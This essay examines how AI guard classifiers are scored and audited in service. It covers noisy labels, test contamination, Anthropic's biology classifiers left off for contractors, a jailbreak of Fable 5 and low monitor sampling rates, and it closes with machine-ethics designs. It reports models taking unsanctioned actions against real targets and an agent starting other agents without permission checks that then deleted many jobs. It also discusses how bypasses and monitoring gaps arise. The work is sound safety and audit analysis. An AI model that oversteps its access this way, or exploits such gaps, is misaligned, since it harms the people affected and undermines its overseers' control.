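Two careful people often disagree about what is harmful, which limits how high a meaningful score can go. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators judged the same 1,050 exchanges. They agreed on 92.6% of them, but most were harmless, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.664. One annotator marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that they agreed on 93 harmful ones. A guard that copied one annotator perfectly would therefore have an F1 of just 0.70 when scored against the other:

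2 × 93 / (161 + 103) = 0.70

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Some researchers label an exchange as harmful because its prompt was harmful, even if the model refused. In the same study, the prompts' labels matched the two annotators' judgments of the whole exchange only 61% and 57% of the time. A classifier that judged exchanges well would therefore score poorly against the prompt labels.

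In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rejudged prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset made for WildGuard. They kept 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. A guard that always agreed with the new judges would be only 72.5% accurate on the original labels. In Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison on five prompt benchmarks, one of which comes from WildGuardMix, the best average F1 was 89.4% and WildGuard's was 88.0%. With labels this uncertain, that 1.4-point gap is weak evidence that the top guard is better than WildGuard.

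Language models can write labels more cheaply and often more consistently than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three language models reading the same detailed definitions agreed with one another more often than three human annotators did. Some of the annotators had put a conversation in one category without checking whether it also fit another. But consistent labels can still be wrong if the models all miss the same things.

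Agreement between models also depends on the task and the judges. Mo and colleagues had three models from different companies label all 32,460 of their items. All three gave the same verdict and exact categories for only 20,133 items (62%), and people decided the rest. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared four automatic ways of judging replies and found only moderate agreement among them on individual cases. Their overall trends were generally consistent, so changing the judge may not change how generating models rank, even if it changes many individual labels.

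Guards tend to score higher on model-written labels if they were trained on similar ones. *ExpGuard* used the same three models to label its training data and its test set, so its guard could gain points by learning how those models label. Bank professionals among its authors checked the finance labels and agreed with them almost completely (a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies). That's reassuring, although they were reviewing existing verdicts, as CourtGuard's legal expert was. They didn't check the medical and legal labels.

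### Test items in the training data

A guard's score is inflated if some of the test items were in its training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set overlapped with its own guard's training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, another common source of safety data, in a training corpus, 185 of them as exact copies.

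The effect on the score depends on how well the guard would have done without memorizing any answers. If it gets 85% of unseen items right and has memorized the correct answers for 21.3% of the test, its accuracy rises to about 88%. That's enough to change the order of closely matched guards, but not to make a bad guard look good. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers also rescored other benchmarks without the overlapping items, and the F1 scores changed by at most 0.017.

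Larger drops on new items are harder to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, but the new prompts were also harder, so memorization may not be the main cause. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that another detector went from a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data to zero on a new one, and attributes this to memorization. But that detector was designed to find prompt injections, and it may have scored zero because the new test contained none, only harmful and harmless requests.

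## How is a guard checked once it is in service?

An audit of a guard in service has to check that the guard is switched on for every route into the generating model, that the system records the guard's flags, that people sample and read its mistakes, and that it withstands deliberate attack. A good benchmark score can't show that a guard is running in service, because researchers switch on the copy they test. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for about 50,000 contractors, and the company didn't notice.

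### The UK guidance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and the safeguards around them. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks is only a starting point. The developer has to turn it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks.
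2. List the safeguards, including the maintenance safeguards that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming and fixed test sets. Outsiders should either produce some of the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan to repeat the assessment, because new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, let outside reviewers criticize the reasoning, and ideally publish it, with redactions if necessary.

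These steps specify what an auditor should ask for, but not how much protection is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) address that question in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a worked example they wrote with AISI staff. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level.

Their measure of a guard is the time it costs an attacker. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and could get Q of them a day from an unguarded model. If evading the guard takes an extra E(r) days in total, then

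p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where p is the chance that the attacker has succeeded after a given time. For a project that needs 100 answers at five a day, the unguarded model takes 20 days. If the guard adds 40 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 60. The guard therefore reduces risk only if some attackers would give up before then, and experts have to estimate how many would. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

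A hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after launch and fixes the safeguards within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk past the limit, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow if an attacker needed only a few answers or a few days. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a bounty for reported jailbreaks as one way to get a continuous warning signal.

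The argument also depends on the safeguards staying in place. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own procedures and a judgment that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. They don't consider that the developer might remove them by accident.

### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Anthropic disclosed such an accident in its August 2026 risk report. The company uses outside vendors whose staff talk to its models and rate the replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off the biology classifiers on all of this traffic, about 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

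The same setting also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. If logging had stayed on, the result would have resembled a shadow deployment, and reviewers could have seen the flags. With both off, the only evidence left was in the transcripts.

A count of zero flags would have shown that something was broken, because a working guard would have produced about 133 even if only one exchange in a million deserved a flag. The developer has to count flags separately for each route into the model, because a company-wide total would not reveal that one route had produced none. A more direct check is to send a test message through every route each day, one that the guard should flag, and confirm that it is both blocked and logged.

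The people on this route weren't a low-risk group. The vendors vetted them, and according to the risk report, many vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

The gap also went unnoticed in a formal review. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the classifiers were still off, rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic now says it hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and has raised that rating to low. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed only the part of the report about AI automating research. An outside reviewer can easily miss a gap like this if the developer chooses which section to send.

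Anthropic learned of a second failure from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers, at a time when the model was available only to selected organizations. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company has since begun building controls to stop its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

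Some testers need exemptions from the guard, because they can't measure what it holds back without access to the unguarded model. These exemptions carry risks. In July 2026, AISI ran one challenge 122 times on several models without safeguards and with internet access. In ten runs, models took unsanctioned actions against real targets (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of safe practices. An auditor therefore needs a list of who is exempt, why, and when each exemption ends.

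### What the later search could show

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, and The Next Web give the same breakdown of the results.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None |
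| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

The search is good evidence against obvious, widespread misuse. It is weaker evidence against a few serious cases, because staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they could find false positives but not misses. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would be of limited help. If staff had read 3,000 of them and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still have been about 0.1%, which is 133,000 exchanges out of 133 million. A better check would be to run the search on red-teaming transcripts already known to be harmful and count how many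 it caught.

Misuse would also be easy to miss among the red-teaming transcripts, since a contractor with that job has an excuse for asking about weapons. Anthropic's footnote about who could have been hired specifically mentions red-teaming roles. If five of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about two-thirds of the time.

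Anthropic bases its conclusion partly on the fact that most of the conversations were short, reasoning that an amateur would need help over weeks to make a biological weapon. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. The short conversations are reassuring about novices who need help throughout, but not about people who are already close to making a weapon.

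Another of Anthropic's searches shows how easily incidents can be missed. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found that its selection method had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

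Anthropic says the contractor gap suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Similarly, if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running rather than a way to fool them.

### How many mistakes does anyone read?

Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents its staff use shows how little humans may review. Claude models check records of the agents' past actions for deception, sabotage and similar behavior. Blocking harmful replies is a different job, but it has the same sampling problem. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding tools, and only 0.2% of other traffic in which an agent used tools. A second stage filters the flags, and researchers read about 50 cases a week.

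At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one of k bad actions is 1 − 0.998ᵏ, which is about 2% for ten actions and 50% for about 350. Sampling at a low rate can show how common a frequent problem is, but it will usually miss a rare one. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred on traffic sampled at this rate.

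Filtering can also hide real problems from reviewers. thezvi notes that the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but for two kinds of traffic it also discards most of the genuine cases. If the filter consistently discards the same kind of case, no reviewer will ever see one. Random losses might be acceptable, since a repeated problem would eventually reach a reviewer. An auditor should therefore read some of what the filter removed as well as what it passed on.

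Some of the traffic had no monitor. In one incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged set an agent to work on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out from the deletions. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

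### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale, because of a single reported bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to do cybersecurity work that its guards were supposed to stop.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer guards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic can't verify nationality, so it suspends both for everyone |
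| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a retrained classifier |

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The administration cited national security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it feared hostile actors could get past the guards. The DeepLearning.AI article says the researchers who bypassed them obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. It discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, serves on Amazon's board.

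Anthropic described the work as routine cyberdefense and a borderline case for its guards, because weaker models, including another company's Kimi K2.7, could also do it.

Anthropic's comparison of outputs is a strong argument about how much harm this particular bypass could do, but the government was also worried about what else might get through, which the comparison doesn't address. Anthropic replied that the researchers had got no further than its wide safety margin, and that nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

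The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, examined the guards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies the praise only to the new ones. The same department had just restricted the models over a weakness in the old guards. If CAISI thought those were already very strong, the export controls look harder to justify on technical grounds. A favorable summary from the company being tested can't replace CAISI's own results, with the number of attempts and failures.

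The retrained classifier's 99% block rate applies to the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't show how well the classifier handles new techniques. A determined user could also keep trying the same technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Repeated attempts may also draw attention to the account.

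Anthropic quantified the new classifier's benefit but not the extra false positives it produced. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it restricted more coding tasks. An audit of the change would have measured both effects on the same traffic.

### Scoring a bypass

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. The common scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting is meant to provide one. The June proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

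| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

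The capability and breadth scores describe what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, while the ease and discoverability scores describe how soon it could cause serious harm. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also planned to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

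On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low for capability gain. That score depends on what other models can do, so the same jailbreak counts as less severe whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker guards. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But if every developer did so, each could dismiss a leak by pointing to the others, and overall protection could fall without any single jailbreak scoring high.

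The June proposal also doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. A powerful jailbreak that only a few specialists could find might rank above or below a weak one that everyone knows, depending on the weight given to each score. Governments and companies could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to take a model off the market.

### What outside testers have found

As of June 30, no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 had been publicly reported. That result is useful only alongside a measure of the effort spent looking for one, such as the estimated 4,720 hours that testers spent on the first constitutional classifiers. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days before its suspension. After June 30, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks.

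Outside testers still find weaknesses that Anthropic misses. thezvi reads the August risk report as showing that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic's safety policy sets a goal for its own red team to outperform its bug bounty participants, but meeting that goal wouldn't show that the team had caught up with AISI. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

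However, bounty participants attack the product that customers use, with the guards on, so they could have worked for years without discovering that the guards were off for contractors. An auditor who checks where the guards are on has to see the company's internal settings, which testing for attacks doesn't require.

Records of actual misuse are another kind of evidence. A threat report from Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It lists none involving Fable. This may be because Fable's stronger guards worked, but attackers had also had less time with it, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

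### What outsiders still can't see

A customer can send harmless prompts to a guard and count how many it blocks. Estimating how often it misses harmful ones is much harder, because that requires dangerous requests, expert judges and permission to test. Outsiders also can't see the full policy behind Fable 5's classifiers, the thresholds, or the error rates for subjects such as virology or network security.

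Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published threshold or list of known weaknesses would help attackers. AISI accepts that developers need not share every detail with everyone. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the public risk report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. But error rates by broad subject would reveal much less about how to beat the guard than thresholds would, and users who work in those subjects most need to know the rates.

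Redaction can also go too far. Anthropic had a Claude Mythos 5 model review the misalignment section of its own report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Claude completed the review in 24 minutes. It judged the section largely faithful but criticized the company for removing one incident entirely instead of publishing a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Claude had far more access than any outsider, but it acknowledged in the review that it came from the company it was reviewing.

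A human reviewer with similar access and no ties to Anthropic would be a better auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports, but it hadn't requested one for the August report.

### Keeping conversations long enough to check them

An auditor can't reread conversations that a company has deleted. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models also helps protect customers whose accounts or keys have been stolen. Anthropic has caught several attackers who were using stolen access against the customer, and it found them only by looking across many requests.

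The contractor search needed more than 30 days of traffic. If Anthropic had kept only that much, a search in April 2026 would have covered about 9% of the eleven months. Longer retention makes slow failures easier to investigate, but it also leaves more private conversations for staff to read or thieves to steal. ai.rud.is expects some heavily regulated customers to leave Anthropic over the 30-day rule. The US civil-liberties group CDT (2025) asked the government to clarify, in its draft guidance on misuse, why privacy matters when companies monitor models after release.

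A company could keep different records for different lengths of time. A log of when the guard ran, which version it was and whether it flagged the message contains much less private information than the conversation itself. If the company kept this log for years, an auditor could use it to confirm that the guard had been on, but not that its verdicts were right. To allow the verdicts to be checked, the company could also keep the full text of a small random sample of conversations, including ones the guard passed.

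### What the law requires

Much of the law relies on documents the companies write themselves. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. What the law requires of a guard therefore depends partly on what the company promised. A sample framework from METR has sections on monitoring after release, keeping records, reporting serious incidents and informing the public, but including these sections doesn't commit a company to any particular error rate.

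California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a maximum error rate for guards. Both define reportable incidents mainly by the harm involved, so a developer may not have to report that a guard was off for months if there was no known harm.

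In the United States, developers voluntarily provide much of the government's access to guards before a release. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. It also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in releases, but argues that any intervention should at least follow a predictable process. In June, an order about which nationalities could use a model changed what its guard blocked for everyone, although there was no published standard for what the guard had to achieve. AISI said in October 2026 that it would work with industry on technical best practice for frontier developers.

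thezvi thinks Anthropic disclosed much in its August report that it didn't have to. Anthropic says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards by then, so outsiders can't tell whether the others had checked.

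## What can machine ethics learn from deployed guards?

Researchers in machine ethics designed separate judges for robots and other AI systems years before guard models existed. They tested most of these designs in simulations or small experiments, while guards now check the traffic of commercial chatbots. Guards do catch harmful replies that the generating model lets through, which supports the idea of using a separate judge. But some of the guards' worst failures had little to do with ethics. A better moral theory won't help a guard that lacks context or that someone has switched off by accident.

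### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" for armed drones, which checks an attack before the drone carries it out. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that performs it, and applies explicit rules based on the laws of war and the mission's orders. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, credit Arkin with introducing the idea of an ethical governor.

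Each rule has a plain-language description and a logical formula. One rule forbids an attack when the drone has identified a target near a cultural landmark. The governor turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compares them with the rules. It permits an attack only if at least one rule requires it and none forbids it. It then compares weapons and release points to limit harm to civilians.

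In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported which rule had prohibited it. In another, the governor found a way to attack a convoy that spared a nearby hospital and apartment building but might have killed the people in a taxi. It allowed this attack because its rules permitted a little harm to civilians.

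Experience with guards supports reporting the exact rule. A developer who knows only that a guard flagged a message can't easily tell whether the rule is bad or the guard misapplied a good one. Experience with guards also counts against the governor's main assumption, that the statements it reasons from will be accurate. Producing those statements is most of a guard's work. HaloGuard has to distinguish a request for help with arson from a question about how investigators detect it, and after that the rule is easy to apply. Similarly, a governor that reasons flawlessly would still permit an attack on a hospital if its sensors failed to detect the hospital.

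The guard and the governor also have opposite defaults. A guard allows anything unless a rule forbids it, while the governor blocks any attack unless a rule requires it. Blocking by default makes sense for lethal force, but a chatbot guarded this way would answer almost nothing.

Changing the governor's permanent rules requires two keys. Anthropic could have used this precaution, since a single internal setting turned off its biology classifiers for outside contractors.

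Arkin told Robohub that he believed the same framework could work for service robots, and that his group had already developed an "intervening" governor for health care. Results from guards suggest that rewriting the rules will be the easier part of adapting the framework to a new setting, since guards trained on chat did much worse on records of AI agents' actions.

### Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer

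Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a judge that chooses among actions instead of only vetoing them. They put two small humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one of which won a game. One robot played a person who didn't know which button won, and the other was an assistant that had that information.

About once a second, the assistant considered five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point at the left or right button. It worked out which button the player was heading for and simulated where both robots would end up under each option. It then scored each outcome for the player:

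q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance between the player's predicted final position and the losing button. A player who ends up at the losing button has d = 0 and scores about 0.08. If the winning button is a meter away, a player who ends up there scores about 0.999. The assistant enforces the option with the highest score if the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, so when the player headed for the losing button, the assistant pointed to the winning one.

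Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that says whose score counts.

| Version | What it maximizes | If the player heads for the losing button | If the player heads for the winning button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Points to the winning button | Doesn't interfere |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walks to the winning button itself | Walks to the winning button itself |
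| Aggressive | The player's score with a minus sign | Does nothing | Points to the losing button |

Predicting what will help someone takes the same ability as predicting what will hurt them, so whoever controls the layer can make it choose harmful actions instead. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

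Deployed guards support the warning about control. An operator can misuse a guard without inverting its scores, by changing what it looks for. Suleymanov and colleagues warned that a vague or overly broad policy could turn a guard into a tool for censorship. Anthropic's hidden safeguards on requests about AI development made the model less helpful to certain users without telling them.

One advantage of a guard that can only veto is that reversing its labels does less damage than reversing a judge that chooses actions. The reversed guard would block harmless replies and pass harmful ones, but the generating model would still refuse many of the harmful requests. The reversed judge would search for the most harmful option.

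The layer also depends on its simulation, in which the player always follows when the assistant points, though a real person might not. The Qwen team had a similar problem when it used simulated continuations to label its streaming guard's training data. The models sometimes continued an innocent opening in a harmful way, so the team added a second check that ignored the continuations.

### Dennis and Fisher's verified reasoner

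Winfield had earlier worked on a robot that could keep people from falling into a hole, with other small robots standing in for the people. The robot normally avoided collisions, but it could move into the path of a person heading for the hole. It always saved a lone person. With two people in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the part that compares outcomes, which they call a consequence engine, in a form that they could verify mathematically. Each predicted outcome gets a severity score, and the engine has a list of whose safety comes first. It begins by keeping only the actions that are least bad for humans:

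A₁ = {a in A : S(a) ≤ S(a′) for every a′ in A}

A is the set of available actions, and S(a) is the total severity of action a's predicted effects on humans. The engine then filters A₁ in the same way for the robot. The actions below are invented, but the severity scores were suggested for the original robot: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Action | Severity for the human | Severity for the robot | Result |
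|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the target | 10 | 0 | Removed by the first filter |
| Block the person at the edge of the hole and fall in | 4 | 10 | Removed by the second filter |
| Block the person farther back | 4 | 4 | Chosen |

Dennis and colleagues verified the engine with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four actions together. They proved that the engine never selected an action predicted to leave a human in the hole unless all the other actions were predicted to do the same.

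The proof that a person won't fall into the hole applies only when the robot believes the person is in danger and has a safe path to reach them. In a simulated world of 25 squares, one of the two people still fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and the person.

In earlier work, Dennis, Fisher and others proved that an agent never carried out a plan it knew to be unethical if it had an ethical one, and otherwise chose the least unethical. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes that result as selecting the most ethical available plan according to a specified policy. The proof doesn't show that the policy is any good. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that people have to set the engine's priorities from outside, and that the engine ignores context and looks only one action ahead.

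Nobody can give a proof like this for a neural guard, because no formula settles every case of a rule against helping with fraud. Developers measure error rates instead. But they could use the verification methods of machine ethics on the ordinary software around a guard, to prove that every message goes through the guard and that no more text reaches the user after a flag. Both properties have failed at Anthropic, once because of a bug in the software around an early classifier and once because of the setting that left contractors' conversations unguarded. These methods may therefore be most useful for the parts of a guard system that involve no ethical judgment.

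### Delphi's learned verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations from existing datasets. One large dataset drew some of its situations from Reddit forums and an advice column. Delphi has no list of rules or severities. It takes a short description and returns a class (positive, neutral or negative) with a brief phrase. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

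*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that Delphi matched the human labels on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen. GPT-4 matched 79.5% without being shown examples. As with Llama Guard on Meta's own test, some of Delphi's lead comes from training on data of the same kind. The people who labeled the examples were mostly educated, white Americans, so the 92.8% measures agreement with them rather than with people in general.

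Delphi made mistakes similar to those of guard models. It rated practicing the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues think harmless wording that usually accompanies good actions can flip the verdict. HaloGuard made the same sort of error in the other direction when it learned to associate Chinese text with harm.

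A guard developer would also recognize the problem of correcting Delphi's judgments. Like the older moderation tools, Delphi learns its standards from labeled examples, so there is no rule to edit. Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they took about 78,000 queries from Delphi's public demo, had people correct the wrong answers, and trained a new version on the results. On statements that a particular group has a particular human right, the rate of disagreement fell from 1.3% in the original to 0.7% in the new version.

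The second remedy adds written rules. The system breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts based on ten moral principles, such as a rule against killing. A solver then looks for the conclusion that leaves the fewest conflicts. For genocide "to achieve a greater good", the solver has to reconcile Delphi's approval of the greater good with the verdict from the rule against killing. An auditor can at least see which verdicts conflicted, information that neither Delphi nor Llama Guard provides.

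Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to help another model write 100 short stories. The other model proposed five possible next sentences, Delphi scored the story so far with each one added, and the system normally kept the version with the highest positive score minus negative score. Human raters gave the finished stories 64.2 for how well things turned out for the characters, against 51.0 when a classifier for cheerful language chose the sentences, and the quality of the writing was about the same. This is good evidence that a fallible judge can improve another model's choices instead of just blocking some of them, although a mistake in this task only makes a story slightly unkind.

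### Does predicting moral opinion mean prescribing it?

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole project. They argue that judging a new situation amounts to prescribing what people ought to do, even though Delphi's designers describe it as a model of what people believe about right and wrong.

They also reject averaging moral opinions. When fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox, their average came close to the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgment. An average of moral opinions often reflects the majority view, which in much of Europe may include prejudice against Roma people. Societies have corrected such views through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi. Nobody is accountable for its verdicts either, because the crowdworkers who supplied the judgments have no control over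 how the model recombines them.

In a revised paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that treating majority opinion as binding would need a further argument, which they don't make. They also oppose using Delphi for moral advice. They defend training on judgments that contradict one another. Moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles, so conflicting data needn't rule out a consistent result.

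The survey comparison works for a research demo but not for the story experiment, in which Delphi's score determined what the other model wrote next. Bielik Guard's estimate that 66% of raters would call a text hateful is a prediction about people, but an operator who blocks everything above 60% has turned it into a policy. Talat and colleagues are right that someone has to defend that policy. Jiang and colleagues have the better argument about contradictory data, although they concede that Delphi doesn't reconcile it.

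Talat and colleagues would prefer safety devices that, like seat belts, protect people without reasoning about morality at all. Guards are fairly close to this, but unlike seat belts, they have to interpret language. The complaint about accountability also applies less to guards than to Delphi, because an identifiable company chose the guard's policy.

The dispute ended amicably. Jiang and Talat (2023) gave a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*, about how it had shaped their research and how they had resolved it.

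### Fast verdicts and later reasons

Delphi answers without working through any reasons. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argues that people usually judge similarly. In its social intuitionist model, a moral intuition is a verdict that appears suddenly in the mind, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of the steps behind it. Conscious reasoning mostly comes afterward, when someone has to justify the verdict.

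Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody had been hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. In another study, people laughed or stuttered when they couldn't find a reason for their verdict, but they kept it anyway. Haidt compares such people to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

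In this model, other people influence a person's judgments more than private reflection does. A friend's argument can trigger a new intuition, and so can knowing what the friend thinks. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict alone, but expects this to be rare. He is describing how people judge, without recommending it, and he offers the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as an established fact.

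Llama Guard fits the first part of Haidt's model well. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" in a single step, then adds a category code that plays no part in the verdict. An auditor who treats the code as the guard's reason makes the same mistake Haidt thinks people make about themselves. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it answers, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content, so it may not explain the verdict either.

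The comparison between guards and Haidt's intuitions first fails at the score. Haidt's intuitions come with feelings, and in the study of harmless acts those feelings predicted people's verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. A guard's score of 0.93 is only the probability of a word, and nothing in the guards' test results suggests that a feeling accompanies it. An operator can also reverse the outcome by moving the threshold, without changing the score.

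The comparison with Haidt's lawyer fails more clearly for a cascade. A second stage that worked like the lawyer would defend the first stage's verdict, but in Anthropic's shadow deployment the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe had found suspicious. A court of appeal might do the same if its cases came from a first stage with a low threshold, which is meant to flag roughly anything suspicious.

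Part of Haidt's picture still applies here. Exchanges that the probe passes never reach the second stage, so for most traffic the quick verdict is final. The probe's score also counts in the exchanges that do reach it.

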